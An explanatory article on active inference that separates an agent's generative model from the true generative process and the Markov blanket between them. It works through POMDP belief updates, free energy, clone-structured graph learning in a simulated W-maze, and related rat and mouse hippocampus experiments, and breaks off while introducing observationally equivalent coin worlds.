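# An agent's generative model, the true generative process, and the Markov blanket between them

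## What the model, the process and the Markov blanket are

In artificial intelligence, neuroscience and control theory, an agent is broadly anything that takes in observations and produces actions, such as a robot, a rat or a bacterium. It cannot inspect the world directly. The *generative process* is the process in the world that produces the agent's observations and responds to its actions. The *generative model* is a joint probability distribution over hidden states, observations and actions, which the agent uses to predict and explain what it observes. The two are easy to confuse because a good model resembles the process and because simulations often use the same numbers for both. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates two other sets, which are statistically independent of each other given the blanket. For an agent, the natural candidate is its observations and actions,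 since everything that passes between the agent and the world passes through them.

The vocabulary has three sources. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, coined "Markov blanket" in 1988, in work on how machines could reason with probabilities represented in a graph. Operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, supplied the standard description of an agent that cannot see the state of its world. The pairing of generative model and generative process comes from *active inference*, a theory developed chiefly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which holds that agents perceive, learn and act so as to reduce a quantity called variational free energy. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) traces Friston's line of work back to a 2006 paper, which derived the need to minimise free energy from a system's need to keep its entropy low. The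 Markov blanket became prominent later, as the theory adopted the language of statistical physics.

### Two POMDPs with one interface

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot finding its way around an office building. Its wheels sometimes carry it too far, and its sensors sometimes register a corner where there is a corridor. Even with a perfect map, the robot cannot determine where it is from a single observation. Researchers call this partial observability, and the standard mathematical model of it is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP has sets of states, actions and observations. Its transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. The agent never receives the state itself, and the observation probabilities give the chance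 of each observation, given the state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

So the agent should remember a *belief state*, which is a probability distribution over the possible states, given its observations and actions so far. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four squares with the goal in the third. The other three squares look identical, and the robot starts out equally likely to be in any of them. It moves east, an action that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west, and does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. No further detail of the robot's past would improve these estimates, so it can discard its history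 and keep only the belief state.

That result has a condition, which Kaelbling and colleagues state at the outset: the robot has "a complete and correct model" of how its world behaves. A single POMDP then does two jobs. It is the world, and it is also what the robot calculates with. Once the condition goes, there have to be two POMDPs. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, keep them apart by writing p for probabilities in the physical world and q for probabilities in the agent's model. With e for a state of the world, s for a state in the model, o for an observation and a for an action, the two look like this:

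Process: p(e₀), p(eₜ | eₜ₋₁, aₜ), p(oₜ | eₜ)

Model: q(s₀), q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ), q(oₜ | sₜ)

Each line lists a starting distribution, the transition probabilities and the observation probabilities. Both lines must include o and a. An agent updates its model using what it has observed and done, so the model must cover every observation and action that can occur. The model's states don't have to match the world's, and may be fewer, more numerous or of another kind altogether. Biehl and colleagues point out that they could even be whole histories of observations and actions. Such a model doesn't represent a world behind the observations, but the agent can still learn and predict with it.

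Biehl and colleagues place the interface at the signals. A robot's action is the command sent to its motor, and its observation is the number its sensor outputs, so motor slippage and sensor noise are both part of the process.

Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022) describe *pymdp*, a Python library in which the agent and the environment are separate objects, each with its own code. The programmer builds the agent from four arrays. A holds the observation probabilities, B the transition probabilities, C the observations the agent prefers, and D the starting distribution. On each turn the environment takes the last action and returns an observation. The agent then revises its beliefs about the hidden states, weighs its possible courses of action and picks the next action. Nothing in this loop makes the agent's arrays match the environment, so they match only if the programmer set them up that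 way or the agent learned them.

In active inference, an agent's model encodes its goals as well as describing its environment. The array C represents goals as observations that the model treats as probable, where a standard POMDP would use rewards. An animal whose model gives high probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees will choose actions that make this prediction come true. The probabilities the model gives to such observations may differ by design from those in the generative process.

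### External, hidden and internal states

A person stands near a stove. The stove's temperature is an *external state*, a state of the generative process. The person's model contains a variable for the cause of the warmth on the skin, and this variable is a *hidden state*. A pattern of neural activity encodes how probable each value of that variable is, and this pattern is an *internal state*, a state of the person. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) warn against confusing external states with hidden states in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*. The two sets may or may not correspond one to one, and an agent's hidden states "may or may not exist in the external world". In their paper, internal states are the numbers that encode the agent's beliefs about hidden states.

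Papers do not always use the same terms. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) uses "internal state" for the model's own variable, which is usually called a hidden state. The word "process" is used more consistently. In *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026), the generative process is the external mechanical system that produces the sensor measurements, and the agent has a separate POMDP as its model.

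Active-inference researchers disagree about how closely a good model should resemble the process. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) intuitively describe the agent's aim as a "synchronization" of model and process, in which the agent's A and B arrays come to approximate the world's own probabilities. In their experiment, the agent sees which square of a grid it occupies, so hidden and external states correspond one to one and the arrays can be compared column by column. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) collects objections to generalizing this aim. The environment is more complex than any brain, and several simulated agents do well with models much simpler than their worlds. The paper proposes that model and process should match in the observations they produce over time, whatever their inner structure. It also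 cautions, for every claim about animals, that a brain need not contain a generative model as a component. An observer can show only that the brain's states change in a way consistent with updating such a model.

### Bayes' rule and variational free energy

Given a model and some observations, Bayes' rule fixes what the agent ought to conclude. Let o now stand for all the observations so far and s for the hidden states that might have caused them. Then

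q(s | o) = q(o | s) q(s) / q(o), where q(o) = Σₛ q(o | s) q(s).

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of each hidden state after the observations. The *prior*, q(s), is its probability before them. The denominator q(o) is the probability the model gave to these observations, summed over every way they could have come about. This sum can be too large to compute directly. With ten hidden states and twenty time steps, it covers 10²⁰ sequences. Simple chains allow a shortcut, but models with many interacting variables or unknown parameters usually do not.

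Active inference therefore uses a method from machine learning called variational inference. The agent holds some belief b(s), which need not be the exact posterior, and adjusts it so as to lower the variational free energy:

F = Σₛ b(s) [ln b(s) − ln q(s, o)].

Everything in this formula is available to the agent, namely its own belief and its own model. Now replace q(s, o) by the equal product q(s | o) q(o). The sum splits in two:

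F = D[b(s) ‖ q(s | o)] − ln q(o).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Here it measures the gap between the agent's belief and the exact posterior. The other part of the free energy, −ln q(o), is the *surprise* of the observations, which is large when they have low probability under the model. (Da Costa and colleagues note that the word implies no feeling of surprise.) Since D is never negative, F is an upper bound on the surprise, and the agent can compute this bound without computing q(o).

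Most papers on active inference write P for the model and Q for the belief. Biehl's notation, which uses p for the true process, makes it easier to see that the true process does not appear in the free energy formula. The gap is the distance between the belief and the model's posterior, and the surprise is surprise under the model. An agent that minimizes its free energy by adjusting its belief has therefore found what its model implies, but this leaves open whether the inference is true to the world, as *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* also notes.

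The process affects the agent's free energy through the observations. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) lists three ways for an agent to lower its free energy. It can change its beliefs to close the gap between them and the exact posterior under its model (perception), change the model's parameters so that what it tends to observe becomes less surprising (learning), or act on the world to change what it will observe. When planning, an active inference agent scores each course of action by its *expected* free energy, a related quantity for future observations. Biehl and colleagues showed that other objectives can replace expected free energy without changing the inference, so the distinction between model and process does not depend on active inference's account of motivation.

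### A sensor that is worse than its model

A prize is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a closed box, and it doesn't move. A sensor gives readings of "left" or "right", each correct 70% of the time, independently of the others. The agent's model matches this process except that it wrongly sets the sensor's accuracy at 90%.

The agent gets two readings, both "left". Under its model, the probability that the prize is on the left and both readings are "left" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The probability that the prize is on the right and both readings are "left" is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. By Bayes' rule, the model's probability that the prize is on the left is 0.405/0.410, or 0.988. With the true accuracy, the two products are 0.245 and 0.045, so the correct probability is 0.845.

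An agent that holds the belief 0.988 has made no inference error. Its gap is zero, and its free energy equals the surprise, −ln 0.410 = 0.892 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If the agent held the correct belief, 0.845, but kept its model, the gap would be 0.263 nats and the free energy 1.154 nats. Lowering the free energy would then move its belief away from the correct value and back to 0.988.

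The agent can find out that its model is wrong from pairs of readings, but not from single readings. The model and the process both make "left" and "right" equally likely, so a long list of first readings from many boxes would look just as the model predicts.

| Two readings | True probability | Probability under the model | Correct belief in "left" | Model's belief in "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
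| left, left | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.845 | 0.988 |
| right, right | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.155 | 0.012 |
| left, right | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| right, left | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two readings of the same box agree 58% of the time, but the model predicts 82%. Averaged over the pairs that the process produces, the model's surprise is 1.528 nats. The lowest possible average is 1.373 nats, which a model reaches by using the process's own probabilities. The difference, about 0.155 nats per pair, comes from the wrong accuracy in the model. On "left, left", surprise is lower under the model than under the process's own probabilities (0.892 nats against 1.238), but it is higher when the readings disagree (2.408 against 1.561).

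An agent can remove all of the excess surprise by learning if it treats the sensor's accuracy as an unknown parameter and opens many boxes, taking two readings of each. Average surprise is lowest when the model predicts that the two readings agree 58% of the time, as it does with an accuracy of either 0.7 or 0.3. A sensor that is wrong 70% of the time produces the same distribution of paired readings, so the agent can rule out 0.3 only by assuming beforehand that sensors are right more often than not. Learning also works here because 0.7 is among the values the parameter can take. A model whose hypotheses leave out the truth cannot recover this way.

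On any one occasion, the free energy depends on the belief, the model and the observations in hand. The true process p enters when the free energy is averaged over many occasions, because p determines which observations occur and how often. A wrong model then leads to a higher average free energy, which the agent can measure.

### Pearl's blanket

Pearl's term "Markov blanket" can be applied within any collection of variables that influence one another. The variables are drawn as a graph without loops, with an arrow from each variable to those it influences directly. The graph and its probabilities together form a Bayesian network. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, define a Markov blanket of a variable as a set of other variables that makes it independent of everything outside the set. Once the values in the blanket are known, the rest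 of the network gives no further information about the variable. They also show that a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents together always form a blanket.

Their example has five nodes. Node 1 points to 2 and 3, which both point to 4, and 4 points to 5. Suppose node 1 is the season, 2 is whether a man has flu, 3 is whether he has hay fever, 4 is whether he is sneezing, and 5 is whether a colleague offers him a tissue. The blanket of node 2 is {1, 3, 4}. The season, hay fever and sneezing all help in judging whether he has flu, but the tissue adds no information once we know whether he is sneezing.

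Hay fever is in the blanket even though it neither causes flu nor results from it, because it is another possible cause of the sneezing. Among people who sneeze, those with hay fever are less likely to have flu, since their sneezing already has a cause. Without information about the sneezing, flu and hay fever are independent within a given season. Pearl and colleagues describe this effect as opening a pathway between two causes. Learning about the tissue alone would also open it.

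The same method gives a Markov blanket for a hidden state in an agent's generative model. The parents of the hidden state sₜ are the previous hidden state and the action that led to sₜ. Its children are the observation oₜ and the next hidden state, whose other parent is the next action. These five variables form a Markov blanket for sₜ, so an algorithm can update the belief about sₜ without using any others. Da Costa and colleagues say they rely on this property throughout their derivations.

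Every variable in a network has a blanket of this sort, because the set of all the other variables is always one. The interesting claims are that some particular, small set of variables is a blanket.

### The blanket around an agent

Friston and colleagues claim that organisms have Markov blankets. They divide the world into internal states, external states and a blanket between them. The blanket consists of *sensory states*, through which the world affects the agent, and *active states*, through which the agent affects the world. Da Costa and colleagues give the skin as the blanket of the human body. For a bacillus, they take the cell membrane as the sensory states and the actin filaments of its skeleton as the active states. The *free energy principle* rests on this partition. It is the claim that any lasting system with a Markov blanket can be described as inferring the states outside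 it. Whether real physical systems have such blankets depends on their dynamics and is disputed.

For an agent whose interface is given, by contrast, one can simply work it out. Biehl and colleagues write the whole loop of agent and world as one Bayesian network. Let m stand for the agent's internal state, its memory. At each step the memory produces an action; the action and the old external state produce a new external state; this produces an observation; and the observation, the action and the old memory produce the new memory. The joint probability of everything that happens is the product of all these links:

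p(e, o, a, m) = p(e₀) p(o₀ | e₀) × ∏ₜ p(aₜ | mₜ) p(mₜ | oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁) p(eₜ | eₜ₋₁, aₜ) p(oₜ | eₜ)

The product runs over the steps t = 1, 2, and so on. At the first step there is no earlier action or memory, and m₁ depends on o₀ alone. Now sort the factors. Some contain external states and no memory:

f(e, o, a) = p(e₀) p(o₀ | e₀) × ∏ₜ p(eₜ | eₜ₋₁, aₜ) p(oₜ | eₜ)

The others contain memory and no external state:

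g(m, o, a) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | mₜ) p(mₜ | oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁)

No factor contains both. Write r for the record, the complete sequence of observations and actions. Once r is fixed, f varies only with the external states and g only with the memory, and a joint probability that is a product of this form is the definition of independence:

p(e, m | r) = p(e | r) p(m | r).

So the whole record of observations and actions is a Markov blanket between the agent's internal states and the external states. The proof assumes only that the links are the ones in the network, with no other path from the world to the memory. It does not assume that the agent is rational, that its model is accurate or that it has a model at all.

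The blanket generally has to include the whole record of observations and actions, because those of the present moment are not enough. In the box example, suppose that the present reading is "left" and that the agent remembers the one before. The prize is on the left with probability 0.845 if the remembered reading was "left", and with probability 0.5 if it was "right". The memory still carries information about the external state after the present reading is known, so the present reading alone is not a blanket. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that there is rarely reason to assume that internal and external states are independent given the sensory and active states of the moment, and often reason to assume the opposite, whereas independence given the history follows from mild assumptions. Some recent work on free energy, such as *Information as Maximum-Caliber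 Deviation* (2026), explicitly states the independence relative to whole paths of blanket states.

### How much can get through

Independence given the record puts a ceiling on what an agent can know. The measure is mutual information, written I(X; Y): the number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. Take the information that the memory M and the record R together carry about the external states E, and count it in two orders:

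I(E; R) + I(E; M | R) = I(E; M) + I(E; R | M).

The term I(E; M | R) is what the memory adds for someone who already has the record. By the factorisation it is zero. The term I(E; R | M) cannot be negative. Therefore

I(E; M) ≤ I(E; R).

An agent's internal states carry no more information about the world than its record of past observations and actions does. They may well carry less, since most agents forget. Biehl and colleagues give their agents a perfect memory, which stores the whole record, so these agents' internal states carry as much information as the record. Computation can bring out what the record implies but cannot add information about the world.

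In the box example, readings can give at most one bit of information about the prize, because that is the uncertainty before any reading. One reading from a sensor that is 70% accurate leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty, so it gives 0.119 bits of information. Two readings give 0.219 bits, less than twice as much, because the second partly repeats the first. The total approaches one bit as the number of readings grows.

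The limit applies to the agent's information, but nothing at the boundary keeps its confidence within that limit. After one reading of "left", the agent with the mistaken model puts the probability of "left" at 0.9. That confidence would be justified if each reading carried 0.531 bits, more than four times the 0.119 bits it carries.

The record includes the agent's actions too. An agent that pushes the prize to the left side knows where the prize is without any sensor. It can also act in order to learn, as the robot in the office building does when it goes to read a sign on the wall. A given record sets a fixed limit on what the agent can know, but the agent's actions partly determine what the record will contain.

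The derivation also assumes that the memory starts out blank and that nothing shapes it before the first observation. A robot that leaves the factory with a map of the building breaks this assumption, as does an animal with inherited instincts, because their internal states match the world before they have observed anything. The independence then holds given both the record and the initial memory, and the ceiling rises by whatever the initial memory adds to the record.

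## A simulated rat in a maze whose places look alike

A W-maze has three parallel corridors that open onto a single passage at one end. Neuroscientists use it to test rats' memory. A rat gets food at the far ends of the corridors only if it visits them in the right order: left, centre, right, centre, then left again. The rat has to discover this rule by trial and error. In *Bridging Cognitive Maps*, Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues (2024) simulated the task with an active inference agent that learns both the layout of the maze and the rule.

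Here the generative process is a small computer program. The agent stands on one of 16 squares and faces one of four directions, which makes 64 possible poses. It can turn left, turn right or move forward. After each action it receives a view of the three-by-three patch of squares around it and a signal showing whether there is a reward. The maze produces only 20 distinct views, so many poses look the same, and all three corridor ends share one view. An observation shared by different external states is called *aliased*.

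The agent must also cope with a second kind of ambiguity. From a side corridor, the next reward is always in the centre, so this *inbound* choice requires no memory. From the centre, the next reward is in whichever side corridor the agent did not visit last. Nothing in the centre corridor shows which one, so this *outbound* choice depends on where the agent has been.

### Several hidden states for one view

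Unlike Kaelbling's office robot, which started with a correct map, the agent in the W-maze has to learn one. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) developed the method it uses as a theory of the hippocampus, a brain region that mammals need for memory and navigation. A clone-structured graph is a kind of hidden Markov model, which is roughly a POMDP without the actions. George and colleagues added actions and required each hidden state to always produce the same observation, while giving each observation several hidden states, its *clones*. The observation probabilities (the array A) are therefore all ones and zeros from the start, and the agent learns only the transition probabilities (the array B). Two clones of "corridor end" share a view and differ only in what comes before and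 after them.

In one test, George and colleagues had an agent take 50,000 random steps through a room with 48 locations and only four floor colours. The graph matched the room's layout perfectly, though the method doesn't assume that space has two dimensions or that a given action means "north". In a room of 9 by 11 squares, with distinctive observations only near the walls, the graph failed to separate a few locations in the middle. Without a record of the agent's actions, the method recovered only part of the layout. An agent may still be able to navigate without that record. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares agents that know their past actions with agents that must infer them from their observations, and reports comparable performance in two navigation tasks.

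### Learning the map from a sequence

Van de Maele and colleagues recorded a long walk that contains a path from every pose to every other. They then gave the model 20 clones for each view, for a total of 400 hidden states to represent 64 poses, and fitted the transition probabilities with expectation-maximisation.

The expectation step keeps the model fixed and works out how probable each hidden state was at each moment of the walk. It uses the whole recording, so a distinctive view at step 50 can settle where the agent was at step 45. The maximisation step keeps these probabilities fixed and re-estimates the transitions by counting:

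new B(s′ | s, a) = (expected moves from s to s′ after action a) / (expected times the agent took a in s)

Both steps lower the variational free energy, the first by improving the beliefs and the second by improving the model. Once the values settle, a pruning step finds the most probable path of hidden states through the recording (the Viterbi path) and uses it to discard unneeded clones.

The centre corridor shows how the algorithm separates two situations that look the same. This example leaves out actions and rewards and assumes that the agent always follows the rule. Half of its visits to the centre then belong to the sequence "left, centre, right" and half to "right, centre, left". The model has two clones of the centre, C1 and C2, and starts with a slight bias. After "left", it assigns probability 0.6 to C1 and 0.4 to C2, and from C1 it predicts "right" with probability 0.6. After "right",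 it assigns 0.6 to C2 and 0.4 to C1, and from C2 it predicts "left" with probability 0.6.

For the sequence "left, centre, right", the path through C1 has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the path through C2 has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The expectation step gives C1 a probability of 0.36/0.52, or 0.692. The other sequence gives C2 the same probability, and the maximisation step replaces every 0.6 in the model with 0.692. Further rounds raise this value to 0.835, 0.962 and 0.998, because the odds in favour of the correct clone square each time. C1 comes to represent "in the centre, having come from the left" and C2 "in the centre, having come from the right".

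A model with only one centre state could at best give each side corridor a probability of one half. Its surprise would be ln 2, or 0.693 nats, at every outbound visit, while the surprise of the two-state model falls to zero. The initial bias is needed because the algorithm would never change probabilities that started at exactly 0.5.

In the full agent, this split happens in a second clone-structured graph, the task map. Its actions have the form "go to the end of this corridor", and its observations are the corridor end the agent reached and whether there was a reward. Four of its learned states encode the alternation rule, with one for the left corridor, one for the right and two for the centre. The two centre states represent the same place with different pasts. They do match something in the generative process, because the program that runs the maze must keep track of which side will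 have the next reward.

Van de Maele and colleagues also trained ordinary hidden Markov models on the same walk and tested whether an agent could reach each corridor end within 30 steps from every pose. The agent with the clone-structured graph succeeded on all 192 routes. The agent with an ordinary hidden Markov model succeeded on 23, and on 32 after extra tuning, because these models did not give the three corridor ends separate states. A clone-structured graph is a hidden Markov model, so a large enough ordinary one could represent the same map. But the clone-structured graph allows only one view per state, which made the map easier to find and fits this maze, where a pose always gives the same view.

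### A belief that sharpens while the view stays the same

Once it has the map, the agent updates its belief state b after every action and observation:

bₜ(s) ∝ A(oₜ | s) × Σ B(s | s′, aₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(s′)

The sum over the previous hidden states s′ predicts where the last action has led, and the factor A corrects this prediction using the new observation. In a clone-structured graph, A is zero or one, so the correction only rules out states that do not match the observation. Any difference in probability among the clones of that observation comes from the transitions.

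A simplified W-maze has three identical corridor ends. The agent's action "one corridor to the right" works 90% of the time and otherwise brings it back to the corridor it started from. From the right-hand corridor, the action always brings it back. The agent receives a view only when it arrives. The side corridors meet the connecting passage at a corner, and the centre corridor meets it at a T-junction. The agent can tell the two corners apart in the real simulation, but not in this simplified version.

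| Step | View | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wakes up | corridor end | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| It moves one corridor to the right | corridor end | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.633 |
| It walks down to the passage | corner | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| It walks back up | corridor end | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the second row the view gives the agent no information, since all three ends fit it. The belief changes because the action moves most of the probability rightwards, and probability already in the right-hand corridor can't move any further. If the agent had moved right again instead of walking to the passage, the probability of that corridor would have been 0.933. The corner it sees after the walk rules out the centre. In the last row the agent sees what it saw when it woke up, but now it is fairly sure where it is.

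George and colleagues found the same behaviour in a graph that had learned a room containing two identical patches. When an agent started its walk inside one patch, the belief was split between the two until the agent stepped outside. When the agent later returned to that patch, the belief stayed on the correct one.

### Planning for reward and for information

To choose what to do, the agent scores each short sequence of actions, or *policy* π, by its expected free energy:

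G(π) = − Σₒ q(o | π) D[q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π)] − Σₒ q(o | π) ln C(o)

Low scores are good. The first sum, the information-seeking part, measures how far each possible observation would shift the belief about the hidden state and averages these shifts. The second sum, the reward part, averages ln C(o), the logarithm of the agent's preference for each observation, over the observations the model predicts under the policy.

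Suppose the agent is at the end of a corridor and assigns probability one third to each of the three corridors. In the real maze, walking down to the passage will show it one of three different views, each of which identifies the corridor. The expected information gain is ln 3, or 1.099 nats. Turning on the spot gains nothing. If the two policies have equal reward parts, G is lower by 1.099 for the walk. Ignoring habits, the agent picks policies with probability proportional to exp(−γG), where γ sets how strongly G affects the choice. With γ = 0.5, the value Van de Maele and colleagues used, it would choose the walk 1.73 times as often as the turn.

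When the agent is certain of its pose, no observation can shift its belief, so the information part is zero for every policy. Seeking information can therefore help only when the agent is uncertain, and the simulation results are consistent with this. In the ordinary maze, an agent that scored policies only by reward did well enough. Van de Maele and colleagues then made the maze harder by wiping the agent's beliefs, with probability one third, each time it entered a corridor. In this harder maze, the agent with both parts chose the right corridor significantly more often than the reward-only agent (p = 0.015), because it went to places with distinctive views to find out where it was. It also took fewer steps between rewards, 23.5 on average against 26.3, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

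The agent plans on both maps. It chooses a corridor on the task map, and that corridor becomes its goal on the spatial map. There it looks only five steps ahead, so Van de Maele and colleagues made states more attractive the closer they are to the goal, so that the agent could find its way to goals farther away. When the agent has reached the goal and its uncertainty is low enough, it passes its most probable pose up to the task map, updates its belief there, and chooses the next corridor.

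### The agent's choices and the rats' choices

Van de Maele and colleagues ran the trained agent for 20 trials of 300 steps, each from a random pose. It got nearly all of its inbound choices and more than 80% of its outbound choices right, far better than an agent that picked corridors at random. Many of the remaining errors came from the low γ. With γ at 16, the agent was nearly perfect on both kinds of choice.

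They then damaged the model by blocking the step that carries the task-level belief forward from one corridor visit to the next. The agent could still infer which corridor it was in. Its inbound choices stayed as good as before, but its outbound choices fell to chance, as expected if it could no longer distinguish the two centre states.

The simulation was meant to reproduce a rat experiment reported in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory* (Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues, 2012). The experiment concerned ripples, short bursts of activity in the hippocampus during which groups of neurons often replay a path the animal has taken. In six rats learning the W-maze, a computer detected each ripple and cut it short with an electrical pulse within 25 milliseconds. Four control rats received the pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds later, and four more had no implant. Over eight days,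 the rats with disrupted ripples made fewer correct outbound choices, and all six learned the outbound rule more slowly than any of the other eight. Their inbound choices were normal, as were their place cells, the neurons that fire at particular locations.

The simulated agent and the rats both had trouble with outbound choices, but most of the disrupted rats ended up above chance and the damaged agent did not. The rats also lost their ripples during learning, and the agent lost its memory after it. In a small test closer to the simulation, Jadhav and colleagues switched three trained control rats to ripple disruption on days nine and ten, and performance declined. The damage to the model is probably cruder, because it removes all memory of the task phase, whereas a rat may have other ways to remember. Jadhav and colleagues point out that even rats with a damaged hippocampus eventually learn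 this task.

The importance of ripples may also depend on the task. Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, found no such impairment in rats that repeatedly had to learn new locations.

When Van de Maele and colleagues instead stopped the spatial map from sending messages up to the task map, the agent went to the centre corridor repeatedly. It still visited the T-junction to check its position, so its spatial belief was working. But the task map gets its observations through the spatial map, and without them the task-level belief could not move on to the next phase. Van de Maele and colleagues offer this as a prediction for animal experiments.

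A harder version of the task had three alternation rules that switched without warning. The agent trained on 8,000 corridor visits and learned four states for each rule. When the rule changed, expected rewards failed to appear and the agent's belief moved to the states of another rule. Blocking the task-level memory now harmed inbound choices as well, because the agent had to remember the rule itself. The share of four-visit sequences that followed the current rule fell from 76% to 17%, and the share in which the agent shuttled between two corridors rose from 2% to 38%. Rats in a comparable experiment by Den Bakker and colleagues made the same types of error, but followed the rule 35% of the time and shuttled 15% of the time. The simulated figures also depend heavily on γ (at 16, the agent with blocked memory shuttled 84% of the time), so they are weak evidence about how rats choose. *The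 choice-wide behavioral association study* likewise reports that reinforcement-learning agents fitted to individual rats on spatial alternation learned in ways "very evidently different" from the animals.

### What the experimenters supplied

The agent learned its transition probabilities, but Van de Maele and colleagues prepared much of what it learned from. They designed the exploration walk to cover every route between poses. For the task map, they steered the agent to the correct corridor 75% of the time. They decided in advance that only the corridor ends matter for the task, because real rats can see the food wells there. They set the preferences by hand, and the agent did all of its learning before it began to act. They also gave the agent each of the 20 views as a distinct, noise-free symbol, so it never had to recognize that two slightly different images show the same thing.

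The experiment therefore shows that the hidden states of this maze can be recovered from a rich enough record of observations and actions, but not that the agent would have collected such a record on its own.

Later work removes some of these aids. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) replaces the symbols with images of handwritten digits, using a new image on every visit, and trains the graph by gradient descent. The model assigned between 95% and 100% of visits to clones reserved for the right place. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* uses a clone-structured graph to map 105 locations with six tile colours, and learns task-level transitions as each observation comes in, from a sliding window of ten. In *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous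 navigation*, an active inference agent extends its map while it explores by linking the places it has visited to places it expects to find.

These methods still need a stock of possible states or a rule for adding them. In *A Biologically Interpretable Cognitive Architecture for Online Structuring of Episodic Memories* (Dzhivelikian and Panov, 2025), the agent creates a new hidden state whenever its memory fails to predict what comes next. This produces too many states, and the memory reproduces the past perfectly but cannot generalise, so the agent then merges states that lead to similar futures. In grids of 100 squares and ten colours, merging two groups of memories of the same colour at random would be right about one time in ten. Merging groups with similar futures was right much more often, provided that each group was large and already consisted mostly of memories from one square.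 The agent cannot check the second condition because it never sees which square a memory came from. Dzhivelikian and Panov note that a randomly formed group is likely to be good enough when few squares share a colour.

In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) start with an empty model. Their procedure adds to it only when its hidden states cannot explain a new observation, and later keeps only the transitions that lead from one rewarded state to another without passing through a penalized one. They demonstrate the procedure on a small arcade game with a ball and a paddle. It learns the structure from the observations alone, but the researchers specify which outcomes are rewards and penalties.

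### Mice that learn to tell identical corridors apart

An animal's brain might solve the problem of aliased observations quite differently. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) observed 11 mice solving it. Each mouse ran on a treadmill through a virtual corridor and could get water at either a near or a far reward zone. A pattern on the wall early in the corridor showed which zone would give water on that trial. Everything else looked the same on both types of trial, including four stretches of plain grey wall. The researchers recorded each mouse's hippocampus for days to weeks, capturing about 4,700 neurons per session on average.

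At first the neurons responded in similar ways to places that looked similar. Early in training, activity became distinct for the different grey stretches within a corridor. Then the same stretch began to produce different activity on near and far trials, usually first in the region before the far reward and later in the region before the near one. By the end, activity in these regions was almost uncorrelated between the two types of trial, although the mouse saw the same walls. In most mice, activity at the start and end of the corridor stayed similar on both types of trial. A good model would do the same, because after the reward the mouse cannot know which type of trial comes next until it sees the new pattern.

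Sun and colleagues also lengthened the corridor on some trials to see how the learned states would change. On near trials, neurons that normally fired just before the near reward kept firing through the extra grey stretch. On far trials, the activity jumped ahead to the pattern for the region before the far reward, as if the mouse had already passed the near zone. When the near zone came into view, the activity snapped back to the pattern for that zone. The activity looks like a belief that follows the old model until an observation contradicts it.

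They trained several computer models on the same sequences. The clone-structured graph ended with separate states like those in the mice, and it was the only model that consistently separated them in the same order as the mice did. Some recurrent neural networks reached a similar end state through a different sequence of changes. Other recurrent networks and standard transformers predicted the next observation with high accuracy but kept very similar activity for look-alike places.

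The match supports the idea that the hippocampus infers hidden states, and makes expectation-maximisation, or something that behaves like it, a good candidate for how it learns them. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker, because the order of separation is an average over animals that varied a good deal, and Sun and colleagues say that further work is needed to explain it fully. Some networks also predicted well without separate states, so accurate prediction does not determine a model's internal structure.

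## Different worlds that give the same observations

The W-maze agent learned from a recording that its designers had planned to cover every route. Suppose instead that an agent has unlimited memory and computing power and can restart in the same world as often as it wants. It can then learn, to any accuracy, the probability of each sequence of observations given each sequence of actions. It can learn nothing more, because only observations and actions cross its Markov blanket. Two processes, or two models, are *observationally equivalent* if they give every observation sequence the same probability under every course of action. Even this agent would have no evidence for choosing between them.

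### Three worlds with a coin

In three toy worlds, an agent sees "heads" or "tails", chooses to "wait" or "hold", and then sees "heads" or "tails" again. In world A, every observation is a fresh toss of a fair coin, and the actions do nothing. In world B, a coin lies under a glass cover, and the agent sees which side is up. If the agent waits, a machine tosses the coin before the next observation. If the agent holds, the machine leaves the coin alone. World C is world B with a lamp in a sealed room next door. The lamp goes on and off at random and never affects what the agent sees.

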